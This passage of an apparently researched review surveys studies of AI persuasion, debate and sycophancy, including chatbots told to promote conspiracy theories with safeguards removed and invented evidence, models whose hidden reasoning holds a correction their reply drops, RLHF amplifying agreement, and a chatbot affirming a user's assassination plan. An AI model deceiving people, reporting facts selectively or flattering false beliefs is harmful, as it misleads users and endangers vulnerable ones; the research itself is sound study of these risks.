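These experiments involved no people, so they can't show how strongly a chatbot's own leanings affect a human group. But even a weak leaning would matter in DeGroot's model. An AI that mixed a little of one fixed opinion into every answer would eventually bring everyone to that opinion, whatever its training weights, because nobody else in the model has a fixed opinion. This would be very harmful if the opinion was false, and very useful if the AI had based it on good evidence.

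Real systems are hard to classify as fast or slow because a round in the model has no fixed length. Developers usually replace a large AI model months after releasing it, and until then its stored knowledge stays the same while people go on talking. The training data also contain much text from before chatbots existed, which preserves people's earlier judgements, much as a high ρ does. Both facts suggest slow updating. But Marchal and colleagues expect future AI agents to learn continuously from their interactions without separate retraining, which could make updating faster.

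Web retrieval updates an AI's answers much faster than retraining does. If it brings in commentary that other AI answers have already shaped, it resembles the fast AI in the model. But it may equally bring in new evidence, such as a clinical trial or an official election count, which the model excludes. The warning about speed therefore applies best where the web has a lot of opinion and few new observations. Developers could in principle let an AI adopt new measurements at once but follow shifts in opinion slowly.

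Different people also use different AIs. Acemoglu and colleagues leave competition among several global AIs to future research, but their equations already cover the case where the AIs have the same training weights and the same persistence. Those AIs give identical answers, so they act as a single AI on which people rely more. Marchal and colleagues have a similar worry, that agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives will converge on the same ways of framing problems and judging evidence. If providers' AIs differ, the result depends on how they differ. An AI for doctors and another for farmers would be close to the local aggregators. A separate AI for each political camp that learns from that camp's opinions would only add another voice inside the camp, and so increase segregation.

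### Proposals for more trustworthy AI agents

Marchal and colleagues propose in broad terms how to build what they call epistemic agents, AI systems that pursue knowledge without constant human direction and shape the information around them. They describe how such agents could mislead one another. For example, an agent that reports on market sentiment could repeat a fictional social media story about a company's collapse as news, and other agents could then spread the report. Agents might also produce material that appears to come from several independent sources, making a false claim seem widely supported.

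Several of Marchal and colleagues' proposals would help an AI recognise such echoes. Cryptographic signatures could record who made a piece of content and with what tool. Agents could carry verifiable credentials, and a standard log could record their queries to each other and the sources used in the replies. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine the logs. C2PA, a technical standard for signing content, already exists but is far from universal, and people could use the absence of a label to cast doubt on genuine material. Signatures also show where a claim came from, not whether it is true. Marchal and colleagues report no test of the logs and verifying agents.

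They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-checked scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that libraries and universities would maintain. In terms of the DeGroot model, a sanctuary is a record of the original evidence that later conversation can't overwrite. Their paper doesn't test this proposal either. Somebody would also have to decide whose knowledge goes in, which raises the problem of training weights again. They want communities to have a say, and the minority result suggests that good intentions won't be enough to get the balance right.

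Proposals about the agents' own abilities are closer to being testable. Benchmarks already measure whether models recall facts, support claims with the text they are given and cite sources correctly. Marchal and colleagues want tests of whether an agent stays accurate as the world changes. For example, an agent that learns there is a new pope should then revise what it says about the Catholic Church's positions. Marchal and colleagues also want tests of whether an agent can judge how far to trust other agents.

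Marchal and colleagues' demand for falsifiability is harder for current systems to meet. They say an agent should be able to list its evidence, state how much weight it gave to conflicting findings, and name the conditions under which its conclusion would fail. Users could then argue with its reasons, which nobody in the DeGroot model can do. But the explanations have to be faithful, and studies they cite have found that a model's written reasoning is often a plausible account of an answer it reached some other way. Longer explanations can also make people trust an AI more without checking it.

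Because users want different things from an AI, Marchal and colleagues suggest a marketplace of models with different approaches, along with clear labels and independent tests. It is uncertain whether such a market would favour accuracy, because people might choose the model that challenges them least. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that some users resent an AI that makes them work harder.

These tests of single agents would not reveal the effects in the DeGroot model, which appear only when a whole group uses the same AI. Marchal and colleagues therefore suggest simulating a social network of AI agents before release, for instance to see if the agents notice an attempt to delete the evidence of a historical event and repair the damage. They also call for studies that follow real users over time, but warn that a loss of skills may take years to appear and that AI may change too quickly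 for long studies to stay relevant. They say that measuring the health of a group's knowledge is still an open problem.

The model's own predictions would be easier to check. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest experiments that vary an AI's training weights. Researchers could ask groups to estimate quantities with known answers, give each group an AI that learns from its members' estimates, and vary how much each member's estimates count and how often the AI updates. Such experiments could measure accuracy directly, as well as how much of the group's evidence was preserved.

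## Does conversation with AI favour true claims over false ones?

Whoever trains or instructs an AI influences which claims it argues for. The harm from a bad choice depends on whether people can tell a good case from a bad one. If arguments for true claims persuade more than equally skilled arguments for false ones, cheap, patient AI persuaders could make a population's beliefs more accurate even if many of them argue for falsehoods. Without that advantage, a more skilled AI only moves people further toward whatever it argues for.

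The optimists therefore need either a truth advantage, meaning that AI is more persuasive when it argues for true claims than for false ones, or some assurance that most AI argues for what is true. Suppose a conversation with an AI raises belief in a false claim by f points if the AI promotes the claim, and lowers that belief by d points if the AI argues against it. If these effects add up, average belief in the claim falls only when more than f/(f + d) of the conversations argue against it. This threshold is one half if the effects are equal and one quarter if d is three times f.

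### The same AI arguing for and against

The dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, including those in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), measured only d. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured both effects in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. (An earlier version had the title *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.)

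Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. Starting with unsure people made the comparison fairer, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so an AI that argued against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

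The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their results.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it promoted the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | Share of conversations that must argue against for average belief to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 53% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 48% |
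| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 29% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, there was no detectable difference on average between how persuasive the AI was when arguing for the truth and when arguing against it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. Large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of people who heard the case for it. The case for the theory persuaded many people that it might have some merit, while the case against it led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

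The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by nearly two-thirds and left the effect of debunking about the same. This was partly because the model failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was told to, often because it began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. Where the model did argue for the theory, it was still only 64% as effective as the standard version, which accounts for somewhat more than half of the total drop in promotion's effect. Among only the theories the model would promote, the truth advantage was about 3 points, with a confidence interval that almost reaches zero.

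So honesty weakens the false side more than the true side, as one would expect if false theories have less good evidence behind them. But the true side's advantage appeared only when the researchers restricted what the AI could say, and didn't come from listeners spotting lies.

### Newer models, corrections and public posts

The fourth experiment tested four newer models from different companies and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The results below are for models told to promote a theory.

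| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%, so people who talked with it believed the theory less afterwards. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, though the other three models show that developers don't do so by default. Among those three, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect, which suggests that lying more does not make an AI more persuasive, but three models are too few to establish this.

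False beliefs that an AI has just created seem easy to correct. After the AI with its safeguards removed had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions for correction were about as favourable as they could be. It came within minutes, and participants were told that the AI had deceived them, which someone misled by a chatbot at home may never learn.

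The conversations favoured true claims much more in what people were willing to tell others than in what they privately believed. In the fourth experiment, participants also drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After an AI had argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After an AI had promoted the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. When the models followed their instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did, though both shifted private belief by similar amounts.

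Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over a claim when their reputation is at stake. If so, this caution could weaken the feedback loop, because AI systems learn from what people write, not what they privately suspect. But nobody published these posts, and what people say they intend a minute after a conversation may not match what they do later.

### Persuasion through volume

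Studies of political persuasion help explain why listeners are poor at telling true cases from false ones. AI persuades mainly by producing many apparent facts, which people can't check during the conversation. The AI in the conspiracy experiments made about 35 claims per conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers tested eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than this basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to information about the person added less than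 half a point on average. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

The strategies and training methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the accurate share of its claims was 12.5 points lower. An automated fact-checker assessed accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professionals.

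The AI's persuasiveness does not seem to have come from falsehoods. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model pushed to produce more claims probably runs out of solid ones and adds weaker ones.

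The effect on what listeners know is harder to judge. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A listener would hear six or seven false claims instead of about one, but also 15 or 16 true ones instead of about five. The study did not measure which claims people remembered or believed. It also cannot show whether opinions moved towards the truth, because a question such as whether to raise a tax has no established correct answer.

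Chatbots can also make more false claims for one side of a dispute than for the other. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, and that the shifts in the other two countries were around ten points. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whose commentary Nature Asia (2025) quotes, point out that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. An instruction to be accurate can't make up for gaps in a model's knowledge, so if the model has more gaps on one side, it will be less accurate when it argues for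 that side. The experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also depended on the model's knowledge, because researchers asked ChatGPT to talk people out of economic misconceptions without deceiving them and left it to work out what most economists think.

AI's ability to produce facts quickly gives it an advantage over people too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, to persuade people by text message on political issues they had researched in advance. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers used the same AI to coach the debaters, the gap narrowed but didn't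 close. When they limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Speed and length have nothing to do with whether a case is sound. A weak case may well win if the campaign making it has a capable AI and its opponents have only human volunteers. True claims could still have an advantage when both sides are equally equipped, but in real disputes the sides often aren't.

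### How true statements can mislead

Even an AI that never says anything false can leave people with a false belief if they misunderstand how it chose which facts to mention. Suppose a drug does nothing, but ten of twenty small trials favoured it by chance. An AI accurately describes six of the favourable trials and leaves out the other fourteen trials. To a listener who assumes the six are a random sample of the twenty, they look like strong evidence that the drug works, since six trials drawn at random would all be favourable only about once in 185 draws. A listener who knew that the AI was reporting only favourable trials would learn almost nothing about the drug.

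Costello and colleagues found signs of this in their own data. In the quarter of promoting conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, the standard model still raised belief in the theory by 11.5 points, about the same as its average across all promoting conversations. Under the accuracy instruction, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 5.1 points. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of what the AI said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate, so a fact-checker going through such a conversation claim by claim would find few errors.

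An AI's account may also be slanted even when it isn't meant to persuade anyone. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, found that accurate GPT-4o summaries of historical events led readers to different opinions than Wikipedia's accounts of the same events did. Every summary leaves things out, so this difference doesn't show which was fairer, but it does show that checking for factual errors isn't enough to establish that a source is neutral. A slant that is harmless in one encyclopaedia article could matter a good deal in a model that summarises history for hundreds of millions of people.

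AI systems can be misled too. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often accept a rumour after reading true pieces of evidence that suggest it but don't establish it.

### Hearing both sides

An opponent would have a reason to mention the ten unfavourable trials that the first AI left out. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, true or false, to a judge who can question it.

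Early tests of debate gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, AI judges that had the same information as the debaters did not consistently do better with a debate than when answering the question on their own.

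Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people, using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue both sides of each debate. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For example, a judge who wrongly believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed would also tend to answer specific questions about them incorrectly. About half the judges began with a false general belief like this. The judges chose between two specific statements, followed a debate or a consultancy, and chose again.

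| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Read a debate and took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Read a debate and voted, with confident judges counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

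A debate that only confused the judges into guessing would have produced more than half of the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, because guessing between two options gives 50%. The percentages also imply only about 92 judges, and that many people guessing would get at least 57.6% right about one time in eleven. A separate group of judges provides better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read a debate, before they discussed it with one another. A return to guessing can't explain that gain, although the gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

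Discussion among the human judges then failed to improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting did better, as expected from Condorcet's theorem when judges reach their own verdicts first. If three judges are each right 61% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 66% of the time, which is close to the result of the weighted vote. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, so they were overconfident but still more accurate than the rest.

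In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about claims on which many people already had firm opinions. They recruited 68 Americans and others through an online panel and asked them to judge specific claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views on the disease and half had sceptical ones.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. The judges began well above chance, so a move towards guessing would have lowered their accuracy. They were also better calibrated after debate, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 against 0.335 after consultancy. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views, but only a statistically insignificant 4.7 points among sceptics.

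Consultancy failed in this experiment even though consultants were more persuasive when they were right. When a consultant disagreed with a judge, a consultant with the right answer changed the judge's mind 75% of the time, and one with the wrong answer did so 51% of the time. But the judge had started out right in 63% of those disagreements, so there were more correct judges to mislead than mistaken ones to correct. To break even, right consultants needed to be about 1.7 times as persuasive as wrong ones, and they were only about 1.5 times as persuasive. The better informed a group already is, the more persuasive correct advice must be, relative to incorrect advice, for an AI that is wrong half the time to do more good than harm.

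In consultancy, the AI argues for a side chosen at random. Ordinary chatbots don't choose sides this way, so consultancy represents them harshly. It better represents a chatbot whose operator has a cause to promote.

### When the judges are AI systems

Debate helped AI judges much less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The likely reason is that these models already knew most of the answers from their training, so a debate gave them little new information but exposed them to a skilled argument for the wrong answer.

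The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief and had them discuss the debates in panels. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were more likely to switch to the majority's view when they were right than when they were wrong. With three judges, a lone judge who was right switched 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge who was wrong switched 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, the figures for judges in the minority were 16.5% and 8.6%. Panels were less accurate when they were required to agree.

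Panels that mixed models and personas showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. With three judges, the reversal was too small to be statistically reliable. The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas, but the results fit the jury arithmetic, in which copies of a judge add little to the judgement of the original. All the judges were AIs, and outnumbered people may behave differently.

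Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time without any debate, far more often than people who had read a debate. On questions like these, asking an ordinary chatbot would have been a better way to get the right answer than judging a debate. Debate is more useful when the AI's own answer can't be trusted, either because its operator wants to mislead people or because nobody has settled the question yet. The experiments provide little evidence about unsettled questions, since researchers need to know the answer to score the judges.

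### Where the advantage comes from

True claims had an advantage over false ones when an AI had to argue from accurate evidence, when the model refused to argue for the false side, and when people decided what to tell others. Human judges also became more accurate when they heard both sides. When a single AI was free to lie, true claims did not change beliefs more than false ones, on average. True claims were at a disadvantage in panels of identical AI judges.

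Most of these conditions depend on whoever runs the AI. GPT-5.2's refusals protect only the people who talk with GPT-5.2, and a propagandist can use another model, even a small one. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and had it give whichever of its possible replies a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Its effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

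## Does the AI add evidence or repeat the user's own opinion?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers decided which side the AI would argue for. In an ordinary conversation, the side it takes may depend on the user's opinion. A sycophantic AI only repeats that opinion, but the user may mistake its agreement for independent evidence.

### Why training on approval leads to agreement

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers train a separate program, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will choose, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the preference model gives those answers higher scores. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Sharma, Tong and colleagues in which raters sometimes preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones.

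Training can make a chatbot agree with users almost always, even when raters only mildly prefer agreement. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. In the usual formula, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by 1.5 raised to a power that increases the harder developers push for high scores. With a power of 10, a chatbot that used to agree half the time would agree 98% of the time.

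The evidence that this happens to real models is mostly observational, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for this training. It is often unclear whether the scores or the method of maximising them causes it. The paper proposes a version of RLHF that stops agreement from rising but otherwise stays as close as possible to the usual result.

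*Via Negativa* argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers doesn't record whether the rater found one better or just more agreeable. That seems too pessimistic. If raters checked the facts and chose the correction 60% of the time, the same amplification would make the chatbot correct people almost every time.

### How often current models give way

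Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured agreement with false claims, approval of the user's behaviour in a personal conflict, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user framed a request. A single study's headline figure can also mislead. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

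The most recent figures come from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model played a user with a false belief. The simulated user never conceded and made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. In 100 conversations the belief was a factual error, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and in another 100 it was a stereotype behind a request for advice. The tested model had "collapsed" if it stated the false belief as true without qualification.

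| Model | Collapsed on facts within 5 turns | Collapsed on facts within 25 turns | Collapsed on stereotypes within 5 turns | Collapsed on stereotypes within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for facts include a few questions that the model got wrong from the start, but leaving those out lowers the 25-turn rates by less than a percentage point. Errors by the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, are a bigger concern. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 86% of a sample of replies about facts. Each conversation ended at the first reply it marked as a collapse, so the chance of a false collapse rises with the number of turns. If it wrongly marked 2% of sound replies, a model that never gave way would still appear to collapse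 in about 40% of 25-turn conversations. Few real users would argue a point 24 times, so the five-turn figures are probably closer to everyday use.

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. This reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed in such models. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply left the correction out. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, but these cases suggest that the model often repeated the user's opinion even though it still had the evidence the user needed.

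### How agreement misleads a rational person

Batista and Griffiths argue that sycophancy can mislead even an unbiased person. In their analysis, a user forms a hypothesis from what she has seen and tells it to the AI. The AI then gives her examples that fit the hypothesis, rather than a fair sample of what is true. She weighs the examples as probability theory requires, and her only mistake is assuming they are a fair sample.

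Suppose she gives her hypothesis a 50% chance and treats each agreeing reply as twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each reply then doubles the odds, so five replies raise them from 1:1 to 32:1, or 97% confidence. But an AI that always agrees would have sent the same five replies if the hypothesis were false, so they are not evidence and her confidence should still be 50%.

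Agreement from an AI that occasionally disagrees is still weak evidence if the AI agrees almost as often when the user is wrong. If it agrees with every true hypothesis and with 90% of false ones, five agreeing replies justify raising confidence from 50% to only 63%. A single objection from the same AI would show that the hypothesis is false, because it never objects to true ones.

Batista and Griffiths prove that average belief in each hypothesis stays the same across a population of such users. Individuals still become more confident. Suppose 100 users start at 50% between two hypotheses and repeatedly tell the AI that one hypothesis or the other is true, choosing each with a probability equal to their current belief in it. Eventually about half of them will be certain of the truth and half of the falsehood. A survey that reported only average belief would show no change, but the users'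 average Brier score would have worsened from 0.25 to 0.5.

### An experiment with a hidden rule

To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them test other sets of three numbers. People mostly tried sets that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was just that the numbers increased, so these sets followed it too and seemed to confirm guesses that were too narrow.

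In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers were even, and an AI supplied the sets. The 557 participants saw 2, 4, 6 and then two more sets from GPT-5.1. After each set, they stated the rule they had in mind and how likely it was to be right. Every set was supposed to obey the true rule, but the researchers varied how the AI chose the sets.

| How the AI chose the sets | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
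|---|---|---|
| At random, from a prepared list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

An AI with no instructions on how to choose numbers had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, where the AI flattered participants but had no instructions about the numbers, 11.8% found the rule. Most people who saw random sets of numbers also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, which shows they knew they had failed.

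More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, perhaps because the task frustrated them. Even if a sixth of the group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%. A larger concern is that the result may not carry over to ordinary conversations. Participants couldn't test numbers themselves, so they depended on the AI for all their evidence, and nobody was attached to a theory about even numbers.

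### Does sycophancy make opinions more extreme?

Batista and Griffiths report that, in 2025 experiments by Rathje and colleagues, brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent afterwards. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) read the same work more narrowly, saying that standard models did not change attitudes on the four political issues tested, but that attitudes sometimes shifted when the researchers made the AI explicitly sycophantic or the opposite.

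*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies of personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends than those who talked to an AI modified not to be sycophantic. The sycophantic AI approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models did. Because both groups used an AI, the result doesn't show whether people would have been better off without one.

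Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who made their decisions without AI. Their 1,500 participants each did ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none at all before making their choice.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their leanings, narrowing the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had expected the chatbot to widen the gap. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about where it would have been without AI. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, enough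 to put the average AI user ahead of about 55% of people without AI.

The AI could contribute more in the decision tasks than in the number task. In the number task it supplied only examples, most of which fitted the user's guess. In the decision tasks it could explain how the task worked, and nearly four in ten of its arguments still went against the user's leaning. A biased selection of useful information can be better than no information. This applies best to short conversations about unfamiliar choices, since Tang and colleagues found that models gave in more often the longer a user pressed them.

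### Does it help to know that the AI is sycophantic?

People who know that an AI tends to agree with them could discount what it says. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulations. The simulated user starts out 50% confident in a claim and voices an opinion in each of 100 rounds. Each round, the AI sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In some rounds it reports one of them at random, and in the others it says whatever best supports the user's latest opinion, even if it has to make something up.

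The more often the AI answered sycophantically, the more often users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. When it always answered sycophantically, half of them became that sure. Restricting the AI to true statements reduced the problem but didn't end it, because the AI could still choose which facts to report. If 40% of the evidence supports the false answer, at least one of two pieces will support it 64% of the time. So if a user keeps voicing the false answer, a sycophantic AI that never lies but picks one of two pieces each round would give her about 64 facts for it and 36 against over 100 rounds, whereas a fair selection would give her about 40 and 60.

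Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew the AI might be sycophantic and who estimated how sycophantic it was during the conversation. Far fewer of these users became sure of the false answer, but moderate sycophancy still misled some. Extreme sycophancy did less harm than moderate sycophancy because users soon noticed it. These users were more vulnerable to an AI that selectively reported true facts than to one that made up facts, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

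In this model, a user who starts out 50% sure of a claim and correctly understands how the AI might behave has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thought possible. A small risk can still affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who noted that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

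Real people are less careful than the simulated ones. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who after weeks of talking with a chatbot came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Torres eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusions continued. In other studies they cite, some people who noticed an AI's flattery trusted it less, while others thought the flattery was fine.

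### Reality distortion in real conversations

The largest study of real use is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using software that kept individual conversations private. They looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. In severe cases, the AI confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information.

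Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Sharma and colleagues think the second figure is probably too low, because people can act on a false belief without telling the chatbot.

Even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that had 100 million. The rate doesn't show how many people are involved, since those conversations could come from 76,000 people or from 7,600 people with ten each. Rare events are also hard to count accurately. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But if it wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate.

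In the cases described, Claude usually confirmed a falsehood the user already suspected rather than inventing one. For instance, a user would say they suspected that relatives or the authorities were watching them, and Claude would emphatically agree. The user then built on that agreement and came back for more. Most users who adopted a false belief expressed no regret, as one would expect if they had mistaken Claude's agreement for evidence.

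Users rated conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential more favourably than average, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A developer who trained a model directly on such ratings would therefore reward distortion. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among Claude's responses to 360 prompts designed to make Claude distort users' beliefs or take over their judgements and decisions. Choosing the responses with the highest scores barely changed how often Claude did so.

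### How people and AI can sustain a false belief together

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler thinks that in cases like these the person and the AI produce the error together, rather than the AI producing a falsehood that the person then believes. She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend across a person and the things they rely on. A standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as his memory. If Otto relied on a chatbot instead and it invented a museum, he would "remember" a place that doesn't exist. Osler would say the error is in the remembering that Otto and the chatbot do together.

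She is more interested in cases where the false belief comes from the user. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told his AI companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai told him he was well trained and that the plan could work. He was arrested in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and doctors judged that he was psychotic.

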